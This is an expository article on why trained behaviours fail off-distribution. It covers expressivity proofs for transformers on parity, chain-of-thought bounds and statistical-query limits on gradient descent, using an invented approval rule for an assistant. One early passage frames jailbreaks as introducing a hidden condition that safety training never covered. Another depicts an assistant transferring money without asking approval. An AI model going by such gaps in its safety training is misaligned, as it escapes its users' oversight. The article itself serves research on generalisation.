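# When trained behaviour fails on new inputs: can the model not express it, or has training not found it?

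## Four explanations for a behaviour that stays on the training distribution

Machine learning builds a program from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers collect inputs together with the outputs they want, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match. The developers hope that the model will also give the right outputs for inputs outside the collection. It often does, but sometimes the behaviour they want appears only on inputs that resemble the examples. For example, an assistant whose training covered file deletions may ask its user for approval before deleting a file but transfer money without asking.

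A developer who sees this can train the model for longer, which costs money and may achieve nothing, or try a new design, which costs more and may be unnecessary. The right choice depends on which of four explanations accounts for the behaviour's failure to spread to new inputs.

### Networks, training and new inputs

Most current models are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, coded as numbers, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. The values of the weights determine which function from inputs to outputs the network computes. The steps are arranged in layers, each working on the results of the layer before. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units (small sums computed side by side) in each layer. An architecture is the network's design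 without the values of the weights, so it defines a family of functions. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, adds a mechanism called attention, which lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions.

Training searches this family using a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones on the training examples. Gradient descent, the standard method, lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The method is local because it uses only the slope at the current weights, which gives no information about better settings far away. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic, which for training grows with the size of the network and the number of examples it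 processes.

A behaviour here is a rule developers want a model to follow in mapping inputs to outputs. The training distribution is the kinds of input that training examples are drawn from and how often each kind occurs. Inputs that never or almost never occur in this distribution are off-distribution.

A network can have zero training loss and still fail off-distribution, because the loss measures only its performance on the training examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. A function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range, and a learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The other 16 inputs each have 19 possible outputs, so 19<sup>16</sup> functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the examples. Equal numbers of these functions give each of the 19 possible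 outputs for the input 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, which would give 0, but the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 also fits all three examples and gives 9.

Trained networks have an inductive bias, a tendency to end up with some of these functions rather than others, which comes from the architecture, the training method and much else. The count therefore does not mean that the function a network learns is random. But the data alone do not determine that function, and the bias may or may not favour the one the developer had in mind. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this point to safety with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E held throughout training, then training on safe answers was equally training on saferous ones. On their account, most jailbreaks (prompts that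 get round the safety training of real language models) can be seen as introducing such a condition.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes most current explanations of off-distribution failures in language models as "post-hoc stories" and asks for quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures. The fund behind the agenda, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, launched in 2025 and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects in its first round.

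### An artificial rule for asking approval

A made-up example helps keep the explanations apart. An assistant checks every request against n yes/no conditions, such as whether the action touches shared files or falls outside office hours. Only k of them matter. The assistant must ask for approval when an odd number of those k conditions hold, and must learn from examples which k they are.

No sensible approval policy would look like this, but the example is useful because parity, the function that tells odd from even, is simple to state and researchers know a lot about how hard it is to learn. When k is much smaller than n, they call the problem sparse parity. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare it to a light bulb wired to k of n switches, where flipping any one of the k turns the bulb on or off regardless of how the others are set.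 With 40 conditions of which 5 matter, there are 658,008 candidate sets. If all the conditions vary like independent coin tosses, a guess that has four of the five right predicts the answer no better than chance, so a learner gets no signal from being partly right.

Suppose the assistant handles every routine request correctly but makes mistakes on unusual ones. In routine requests, only one of the k conditions ever varies, and the others never hold. In unusual requests, several of them vary.

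### Inexpressible, search-hard, slow or underdetermined

The network may be unable to compute the rule. In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) defines a rule as expressible within a class of functions if some function in the class agrees with the rule on every input. Zhao points out that the class must be restricted, since the class of all functions contains every rule. For a network, the class consists of the functions its weights can produce at a given size, numerical precision and input length. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), lists depth, width, precision, input length and positional encoding (how a transformer marks the order of its inputs) as resources on which a transformer's abilities critically depend. A behaviour is inexpressible when no setting of the weights computes it within those limits. However much it was trained, the assistant would then make mistakes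 on some unusual requests, because no weights exist that would avoid them.

If a model cannot express a behaviour, it needs a different architecture or a chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A chain of thought can make the behaviour expressible because the network runs again for each piece of text it adds. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that a transformer can simulate any computation if it is given enough of these steps. This means that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them.

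And finding them can be the whole difficulty. A behaviour is search-hard when it is expressible but the training method would need more steps or more numerical precision than any realistic budget supplies. In the approval case, suitable weights exist, but the slope of the loss carries so little information about which k conditions matter that the assistant is still guessing on unusual requests when the money runs out. (For parity this is more than a suspicion, since theorists have proved lower bounds on the number of queries that such a search needs.)

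*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes a less contrived obstacle, using a trivial language in which each sequence repeats one symbol. The paper proves that a transformer can express this language for a vocabulary of any size, with weights that could be chosen by hand. It then reports training a transformer with 106 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on 41 million symbols of text. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 symbols to 131,072, which the paper attributes to a bottleneck in the gradient at the network's last layer. Because the amount of training text was fixed, the experiment doesn't show whether a larger but affordable run would have closed the gap between what the model could express and what it learned. It does show that such a gap can arise on a task whose solution a person could write down at once.

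For a search-hard behaviour, the developer should change the training signal, for instance by starting with easier cases or giving feedback on intermediate steps. The developer can also change the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimizer affects which solution training reaches as well as how fast, so judging a model by what its architecture can express may mislead. In one example, small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits two classes at a time. Networks trained with Adam, a common optimizer, lost much more of their ability to recognise earlier digits than networks trained with an alternative called Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not fix this. The optimizer matters even more for a large model that already exists,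 because developers can no longer change its architecture but can still choose how to train it further.

The optimistic explanation is that the model can express the behaviour but learns it slowly, so the same training method would produce it with a feasible increase in compute. In this case, a few unusual requests did get into the training data, and the assistant would have learned to handle them correctly if the developer had trained it for, say, ten times as many steps.

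*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) studied a toy network simple enough to work out by algebra which targets it could represent. All 510 training runs on unrepresentable targets failed, while 74 of the 75 runs on representable targets succeeded. When the researchers reran the one representable case that failed, with 8,000 steps and a cap on the size of the updates, the training loss fell to zero from every random starting point. The original failure was therefore one of optimization, but the rerun changed two things at once, so its success can't be attributed to the extra steps alone. The researchers also knew beforehand that a solution existed, which developers of large models don't know.

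A long stretch without progress is weak evidence against the explanation that training is merely slow. In the small transformers studied in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), the attention weights received no useful signal about the important symbol until the output layer had become informative. The paper suggests that this lag may help explain why transformers sometimes learn a task abruptly.

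Finally, the behaviour may be underdetermined, meaning that other functions fit the training data equally well but differ from the behaviour off-distribution. If the assistant saw only routine requests, the rule "ask when this one condition holds" fit them all perfectly, leaving no error for training to correct. The remedy is to choose data on which the competing rules disagree. Zhao describes an extreme case in which no data help, because competing hypotheses produce identical observations under every possible form of interaction. The approval rule is far from that extreme. When that one condition holds together with exactly one other of the k, the assistant should ask under the simpler rule but not under the approval rule. A single such example is enough to refute the simpler rule, provided that somebody thinks to include it.

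### Why "cannot" and "not yet" are too coarse

The usual choice between "the model cannot do this" and "it has not had enough training yet" groups inexpressible and search-hard behaviours together under "cannot". The two are easy to confuse because training never succeeds in either case. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of training. The theories' predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than their predictions that a task would be easy, which often rest on hand-constructed weights that training may never find. Yet a correct prediction of hardness could still come with the wrong explanation. Several of the theories class parity as hard because transformers, as those theories model them, cannot express it. In the experiments, however, the transformers failed to fit even their training examples, which Altabaa and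 colleagues take as a sign of an optimization barrier instead. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) also treats the difficulty as one of learning, and proves that transformers cannot learn parity once the inputs are long enough. A developer who mistook such a failure for a limit of expression might replace the architecture unnecessarily.

"Not yet" can also mislead, because it implies that more training will produce the behaviour. If the behaviour is underdetermined, training may do nothing to favour it. Zhao warns that treating different reasons for failure as the same leads to wasted resources and misplaced optimism, and an assistant with a perfect training score could easily lead to both.

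More than one explanation can apply to the same behaviour. Once the developer adds unusual requests to the data, the approval rule is no longer underdetermined, but it may then turn out to be search-hard. The line between slow and search-hard depends on how much compute the developer can use, so a behaviour can move from search-hard to slow when more compute becomes available, even if the network and the task stay the same.

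"More compute" is ambiguous too, since it can mean more training steps, a larger model or more fresh data. Edelman and colleagues show on sparse parity that these can partly substitute for one another. They trained small networks 50 times for each combination of dataset size and width, and found that a wider network could often succeed with fewer examples. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which happen to let a few units pick out the relevant inputs easily. A wider layer has more of these units. A developer can also compensate for having less of the other resources by restarting training several times and keeping the run that works.

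Longer training, a larger model and more data each address a different explanation. Training longer on the same examples may produce a behaviour that is slow to learn. It adds no information about which of two equally well-fitting rules the developer wanted, although it may still move the network from one rule to the other. Increasing the model's size changes what it can express, so a larger model's success does not settle whether the smaller one could have succeeded with more training. Fresh examples from the same distribution make the slope estimates more precise, but if that distribution contains only routine requests, they provide little information about unusual ones.

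## Proofs about what a transformer can and cannot compute

A proof that a network can express a behaviour only needs to give one setting of the weights that produces it. An impossibility proof is harder because it has to rule out every setting, including those that no training run would reach. The result then holds for any data, optimizer or training budget, but only for the class of networks defined in the proof. Small changes to that class have repeatedly reversed the conclusion about whether transformers can compute parity.

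### A few units are enough for the approval rule

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, review a 1986 construction that computes parity with threshold units. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

For three bits, three such units each add up the bits. Their thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so they detect whether at least one, at least two or all three bits are 1. A fourth unit adds the outputs of the "at least one" and "all three" units, subtracts the output of the "at least two" unit, and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5.

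| Number of ones | At least one? | At least two? | All three? | Combined sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (odd) |

The same design covers the approval rule. With 5 relevant conditions among 40, five units with thresholds from 0.5 to 4.5 give weight 1 to the relevant conditions and weight 0 to the other 35, and a sixth unit combines their outputs with alternating signs. This works for any choice of five conditions, so a network with room for six such units can express all 658,008 versions of the rule. If such a network still makes mistakes on unusual requests, the cause is not an inability to express the rule.

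Transformers can easily express this kind of rule too. Under all seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared, the parity of a fixed number of positions is easy. The disputed case is the parity of all the bits in an arbitrarily long input.

### What an impossibility proof about transformers covers

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and represents each one as a list of numbers, to which it adds a code for the token's position. In each layer, each attention head computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and gives each position a weighted average of numbers from across the input. Then a small feed-forward network, the same at every position, transforms each position's numbers separately. Many transformers also rescale the numbers after these steps (layer normalization). In the decoder-only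 design used in today's large language models, a causal mask stops each position from drawing on later ones, and the answer comes from the last position.

A typical impossibility proof fixes the number of layers and heads, and often also the width and the precision (how many bits are used to store each number). It then shows that for every setting of the weights, there is some input length beyond which the network gets at least one input wrong. This length may differ between settings. No network of this kind is therefore right at all lengths, but the proof leaves open how well one does on short inputs.

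### Parity under changing assumptions

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that no transformer with hard attention computes parity at all input lengths. In hard attention, each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits to values that attract the highest scores in the lowest layer. Each head in that layer then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, so the proof treats the layer as part of the input and repeats the step on the next layer. After this has been done for every layer, the output depends on at most c of the free bits, where c does not grow with the length of the input. A long enough input therefore contains a free bit that does not affect the output. Flipping this bit changes the parity, so the network must be wrong either before or after the flip.

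This proof holds for weights of any size and whatever the feed-forward networks compute, so making those networks larger does not help. It does not rule out every function that depends on all the bits. For instance, a hard-attention transformer can check whether all bits are 1, because one head can attend to a 0 if there is one, and a single 0 is enough to determine the answer, whereas parity can't be determined without knowing every bit.

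Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. For soft attention, Hahn proved only that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the network's output by at most a constant divided by n. As inputs get longer, the outputs for odd and even strings move closer together, and the network's confidence in its answer falls towards 50%. It could still be right every time, by a tiny margin. Hahn pointed out that proving a result for soft attention as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

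Chiang and Cholak then found a soft-attention transformer that is right at every length. It has two layers:

- In the first layer, a head attends equally to all positions, so it averages the bits and obtains k/n, where k is the number of ones. Position i also carries the number i/n in its position code. The feed-forward network compares the two numbers and marks the position where i equals k.
- In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

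The construction made no mistakes on random strings of up to 1,000 bits. Its margin is as small as Hahn's result requires. When n is even, the final number is at most 2/n² away from zero, so at n = 1,000 the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.5000005. Layer normalization can bring the probability of the correct answer arbitrarily close to 1, but only if it omits the small constant that practical implementations add for numerical stability.

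The result changed because soft attention can average over the whole input, which lets it count, while a hard-attention head attends to only one position. The construction also needs the position code i/n, which depends on the length of the whole input. Under a causal mask, most positions cannot access that length. Later constructions avoided this code but needed other impractical features, such as hard attention or layer normalization without the stabilising constant.

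*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a construction that needs none of these features but uses two more layers. The transformer uses soft attention without layer normalization, its position codes do not depend on the input's length, and it works with or without a causal mask. It splits the input into interleaved parts and, for each part, directs attention almost entirely to the position whose number equals the count of ones. It reads off whether the count is odd or even at that position, then combines the answers for all the parts. Attention can be this sharp because the position codes grow along the input. One entry is the tenth power of the position, which reaches 10<sup>30</sup> at position 1,000. A network with a fixed number format can represent such numbers only up to some length, so the proof that a transformer can compute parity still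 depends on an assumption about precision.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer cannot compute parity, even with numbers of unlimited precision. Chiang and Cholak had already shown that two layers can, so two is the minimum. The impossibility proof uses average sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that alter a function's output, averaged over all inputs. For three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3, since every change alters the output. The majority function, which tells whether most of the bits are 1, has an average sensitivity of 1.5.

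In a one-layer transformer, each position's contribution to the final weighted average depends on its own bit and the last bit. Once the last bit is fixed, each head's output is a ratio of two simple sums over the other bits. The network's decision then depends on a fixed number of inequalities between polynomials of limited degree. A known theorem bounds the average sensitivity of such decisions at roughly √n, up to powers of log n. Parity has average sensitivity n, so no setting of the weights in a single layer is sensitive enough to compute it on long inputs. The bound does not rule out the approval rule, because that rule's average sensitivity stays at k, the number of relevant conditions, however many irrelevant ones the developer adds.

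### A ceiling from circuit complexity

For more complicated functions, theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. TC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth stays constant as inputs grow and whose size grows at most polynomially with input length. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that soft-attention transformers cannot solve problems outside TC<sup>0</sup>, even if the number of bits per stored number also grows polynomially with input length. This is because constant-depth circuits of this kind can compute a transformer's sums, products, divisions, square roots and exponentials to the required precision, and a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth constant.

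TC<sup>0</sup> is only a ceiling. Parity lies below it, but that alone does not show that a transformer can compute parity.

Which problems lie above the TC<sup>0</sup> ceiling depends on an unproved conjecture. Chiang's example is working out whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true. Transformers can check that the brackets in such formulas match, but they cannot evaluate formulas of every length if TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists generally believe it is smaller, but Altabaa and colleagues still treated this as a conjecture in October 2026. A developer who blames TC<sup>0</sup> for an assistant's trouble with nested conditions is therefore relying on the conjecture as well as on Chiang's theorem.

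Lower precision tightens the upper bound on what a transformer can compute. Altabaa and colleagues note that soft-attention transformers with a constant number of bits per number fall within AC<sup>0</sup>, which is TC<sup>0</sup> without the majority gates. Circuits in AC<sup>0</sup> can compute neither parity nor majority, and the proof of this does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

### Composing functions with one layer too few

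TC<sup>0</sup> includes all constant depths, so a TC<sup>0</sup> bound can't show whether one more layer would help. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit that distinguishes each depth from the next, without relying on an unproven conjecture.

The task is to apply L functions in sequence. Each function after the first takes the previous result and a new piece of information. For example, an assistant might have to look up who owns a file, then who managed that owner on a given date, then whether that manager requires approval for a given type of request. The prompt contains the complete table for each function, followed by the query.

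A decoder-only transformer with L + 1 layers can solve this task with a width that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the prompt length. With L layers, the width has to grow as a power of n. Specifically, a transformer with L layers fails whenever the product of the number of heads, the dimension of each head and the bits of precision is at most n raised to the power 2<sup>−4L</sup>.

The causal mask makes this task difficult. The table for the last function comes first in the prompt, so the positions that hold it have no information about which entry the query will require. Later positions have to retrieve the information step by step, and a narrow network can carry only a little of it per layer. An encoder, a transformer without the mask, needs only about log L layers for the same task.

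The result may not extend to simpler chains of facts in which no new information enters at each step, such as finding the employer of a friend's teacher. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that it appears to be an open question whether a similar bound holds for these chains.

Limits on width also depend on how theorists model attention. Altabaa and colleagues constructed a family of retrieval tasks with a difficulty parameter m. A single soft-attention head solves them with a width proportional to m. If the heads can only average all positions equally, the width has to grow almost as fast as 2<sup>m</sup>. A proof about the simplified heads would therefore greatly overstate the width a real transformer needs for these tasks.

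### How many steps a chain of thought needs

A chain of thought eases these limits. Even a one-layer transformer can solve Chen and colleagues' task by writing down the result of each function in turn, which takes L steps. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time.

To compute parity, the model can write down the running answer after each bit. Each new symbol then depends only on the previous one and the next bit, but the chain is as long as the input. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that, for hard-attention transformers, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits.

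Their proof extends Hahn's. After fixing the bits that capture the heads' attention, one can determine each symbol of the chain by fixing a limited number of further bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines the whole chain and the answer while most of the input is still free. But the input's parity is undetermined while even one bit is free, so a transformer cannot compute parity with a chain that short.

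Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for finding the median of a list, deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, and computing the middle digit of a product. They also construct a chain that computes the whole product of two N-digit numbers in about N log N steps, far fewer than the roughly N² steps of long multiplication.

The content of the chain matters too. If the model writes only dots before its answer, the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any polynomial. In training experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers still learned parity when the chain kept about every third running answer, but not when it kept far fewer. The proofs cover hard attention and the worst-case input. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another form of attention would allow much shorter chains that training can also find.

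### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network's size also limits how smooth its output can be between training examples. This matters if a developer wants an assistant's decisions to stay the same when a request changes slightly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in input that causes it. A small constant means slight changes to the input have only slight effects on the output.

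Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers and a partly random label. If the model fits the labels more closely than their randomness warrants, its Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit change in input) must be at least of order √(nd/p). Ignoring constant factors, a model with 10,000 parameters that fits 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each this closely has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. Lowering the bound to 1, so that the model can be smoother, takes a million parameters, which is d times as many.

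The proof is a counting argument. When d is large, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If the function is chosen before the examples are drawn, the chance that it fits n random labels is therefore at most about e<sup>−nd/L²</sup>. A model with p parameters can produce roughly e<sup>p</sup> noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the bound.

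No training method can avoid this, because the bound covers every function that the model can produce. The bound assumes that the labels contain noise and that the inputs are spread out roughly like a high-dimensional bell curve. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the condition on the inputs, but the bound becomes weaker in some cases. The bound doesn't apply to a model that stops fitting the training data once its error reaches the noise level.

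Bubeck and Sellke applied their formula to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, and estimated that a robust classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, mainly because nobody knows the right value of d for photographs. If the estimate is roughly right, a network can be large enough to express a fragile version of a behaviour but too small to express a robust one.

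### Whether a proof applies at real input lengths

Deployed models have a maximum input length, and at any fixed length a large enough network can store all the answers in a lookup table. A developer should therefore put the model's actual values, such as its size and maximum input length, into an impossibility proof before using it to explain a failure.

Chen and colleagues' theorem excludes no usable transformer. A transformer with two layers, one head of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers is tiny by current standards. Even for this model, the theorem rules out composing two functions only when n<sup>1/256</sup>, where n is the prompt length in tokens, reaches 1,024, the product of heads, dimension and bits. That takes a prompt of more than 10<sup>770</sup> tokens. For a prompt of a million tokens, n<sup>1/256</sup> is about 1.06.

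Hahn's proof has a similar gap. It shows that at most c input bits can influence the output, but for a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, c is above one billion even with the smallest values the proof's conditions allow. On inputs shorter than that, the proof does not rule out that the transformer can compute parity, although a sharper argument might.

Majority is a test of the AC<sup>0</sup> ceiling. Real transformers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so under this ceiling they cannot compute majority at every length. But Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that learned majority and solved it on inputs longer than any in training.

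Training may fail to find a solution even when a construction proves that one exists. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their parity construction, and none learned the task.

Failures on short inputs are hard to attribute to the architecture. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions when their domain (the set of possible inputs) has more elements than the layer has parameters. The paper also gives examples of full-size language models getting compositions wrong on short prompts. The theorem does not cover those cases, so they must have another explanation. One possibility is that the right weights exist but gradient descent did not reach them.

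## Lower bounds on what gradient descent can find

A failed training run does not show whether more training would have found the right weights. A lower bound on search can sometimes settle this. Such a bound is a proof that every learner of a certain kind needs at least some number of steps, whatever the network's design, and a developer can compare that minimum with the number of steps they can run. The best-known bounds of this kind rely on the fact that gradient descent with large batches depends on its examples only through averages.

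### A gradient as a batch of averages

The statistical query (SQ) framework, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s, describes learners that work from averages. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, define an SQ learner as one that picks a function in each round that gives every labelled example a number between −1 and 1. The learner then receives the average of that function over the training distribution, with an error of up to a tolerance t. After some number of rounds, it outputs its predictor. In the approval example, one query could measure how strongly the right answer depends on condition 7.

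A gradient contains one such average for each weight. The average is taken over the slopes of the loss for the individual examples. If these slopes are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, one training step of a network with a billion weights amounts to a billion queries. The replies are inexact because a batch contains only some of the possible examples and because computers round numbers. An average over b examples is typically off by about 1/√b, so a batch of 10,000 corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.01.

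Only part of the gradient depends on the target, the rule that the network should learn. With squared error, the gradient for one weight on one example is proportional to the network's output minus the label, multiplied by how much the output changes when that weight increases slightly. The label matters only through its product with that change. Averaged over the examples, this product measures the correlation between the target and one direction in which the network can move. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, use this to explain why gradient descent fails to learn some targets. If neither the network nor any slightly altered version of it correlates with the target, the gradient doesn't indicate which changes would bring the network closer to the target, and training makes little or no progress.

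### Counting the queries for a hidden parity

Parity is the extreme case. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. When all inputs are equally likely, the parities of two different sets agree on exactly half the inputs, so their correlation is zero.

Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown set. A short argument limits how many candidate sets one query can rule out:

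- Any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies the label by some function g of the input, where g lies between −1 and 1. The first part has the same average whatever the hidden set is.
- Suppose the reply is simply the average of the first part. This reply is within the tolerance for every candidate whose parity has a correlation of at most t with g, so it rules out none of them.
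- The parities are uncorrelated and their squares average 1, so they behave like perpendicular directions of length 1. By Bessel's inequality, the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most the average of g², which is at most 1. At most 1/t² of the parities can therefore have a correlation above t.

Each query thus eliminates at most 1/t² candidates, so a learner that starts with N candidates needs about N × t² queries to identify the right one. The SQ dimension of a class is the number of nearly uncorrelated targets it contains. Similar counting gives a lower bound for any class with a large SQ dimension.

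With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, a query eliminates at most 10,000 candidates. The last column of the table shows the number of queries divided by one billion, because a network with a billion weights makes a billion queries in each step.

| Bits in the hidden set | Candidate sets | Minimum queries | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 7.5 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 1 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 2 |
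| 20 | 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| 30 | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

For a hidden set of 10 bits, two steps make enough queries to meet the bound. For 20 bits, training needs at least about 54 million steps, which would take two months at ten steps a second. For 30 bits, it would take more than 9,000 years at that rate. Attributing a failure to SQ-hardness therefore requires calculating the bound for the actual sizes. For the 658,008 versions of the approval rule, the minimum is 66 queries. Even a tiny network makes more than that in a single step, so this bound can't explain why an assistant of that size fails to learn the rule.

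Parity is hard because gradient descent has to extract the answer from averages over examples, even though the data contain enough information to determine it. Identifying one of 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> sets takes about 44 bits, and each label supplies at most one bit, so at least 44 examples are necessary. Sixty are almost always enough, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates.

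Making the tolerance t ten times smaller cuts the number of queries by a factor of 100, but each average then needs 100 times as many examples. Gradient descent therefore still computes about N slopes for individual examples, which is roughly as much work as testing the candidates one by one.

The bound is a minimum, and a network trained with enough queries may still fail because its slopes may overlap or miss the right candidates. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that one kind of gradient training comes close to the minimum. They count the slope for each weight on each example as a query. Counted this way, the lower bound grows like n<sup>k</sup> for a fixed number k of relevant bits among n. They train a two-layer network using only the sign of each slope and ignoring slopes near zero, and the number of examples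 it needs grows like n<sup>k−1</sup>. Each example supplies n slopes per unit, so the total matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on k.

Growth rates like these are a poor guide to how much computation is actually needed. With n = 100 and k = 10, n<sup>k</sup> is 10<sup>20</sup>, nearly six million times the number of candidate sets.

### One rule or a class of rules

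The counting argument requires many candidate rules. If the developer already knows the rule, there is only one candidate, and the minimum number of queries is zero. Abbe and Sandon point out that a network can be set up in advance to compute any known function that an ordinary program computes efficiently. Lower bounds of this type therefore cannot show that a particular parity is hard to learn from every set of starting weights.

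The bound applies again when the starting weights are random. Random weights give no input bit an advantage, so every set of k bits is equally hard to find. If training fails for a randomly chosen set, it also fails for any particular set of that size.

Abbe and Sandon illustrated the difficulty with images of a 13 × 13 grid whose squares were randomly black or white. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned to classify its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The label depended on every square in the grid, and there is only one set of that size. Abbe and Sandon argue that the parity of half the squares would have given the same result, and there are extremely many sets of that size. The experiment is not a clean test of the bound, because the network could memorise its small, fixed set of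 training images, after which little gradient remained to drive further learning.

### Learners that escape the bound

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds a hidden parity almost immediately. Each example gives one equation, with an unknown for each bit that is 1 if the bit belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. With n bits, slightly more than n examples are enough to recover the set. For 100 bits, this takes about a million elementary operations, whatever the size of the set.

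Gaussian elimination escapes the SQ bound because it uses every example exactly instead of averaging. It also needs correct labels. When some labels are wrong, researchers believe that no efficient method can learn parity. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, note that the only problems then known to be exponentially SQ-hard but efficiently solvable involved linear equations of this type. A problem with an SQ bound is therefore usually, but not always, hard for other methods too.

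Gradient descent can avoid the bound if each step uses a single example. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020), the starting weights make the network work like a general-purpose computer, and the gradient steps feed examples into it. Training one example at a time can then simulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. The starting weights do not depend on the hidden rule, and the method tolerates moderate noise.

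Abbe and Sandon also prove that this fails when each step averages over the whole distribution, or a large enough batch, and the gradients contain some noise. They measure difficulty by cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two rules drawn at random from the class. For parities of k bits, it is about 1 divided by the number of candidate sets, because two parities are uncorrelated unless they use the same set. If cross-predictability is small enough, noisy gradient descent stays close to 50% accuracy from any starting weights. One objection to the counting argument above is that it allows the least helpful reply within the tolerance, while real sampling errors are random. Abbe and Sandon's proof answers this objection because it uses random noise.

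Abbe, Kamath and colleagues found that what gradient descent can learn depends on batch size and numerical precision together. Suppose the computer rounds each average over a batch of b examples to a multiple of ρ. A single example changes that average by about 1/b, so fine rounding preserves traces of individual examples. If b is below 1/(8ρ), gradient descent can imitate any learner that works from examples, again starting from specially built models. When b is well above (log n)/ρ², the rounding hides the random differences between batches, and gradient descent is no more powerful than an SQ learner. If ρ is 1/1,024, the first range covers batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the second begins in the millions. Their results don't settle what happens in between.

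Developers do not start training from weights that simulate a computer, so these exceptions show more about what a theorem must assume than about what an ordinary training run will do. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from random weights fails, even without added noise, when the target is nearly uncorrelated with the functions that random networks compute. If they are right, low correlation would also explain many ordinary failures.

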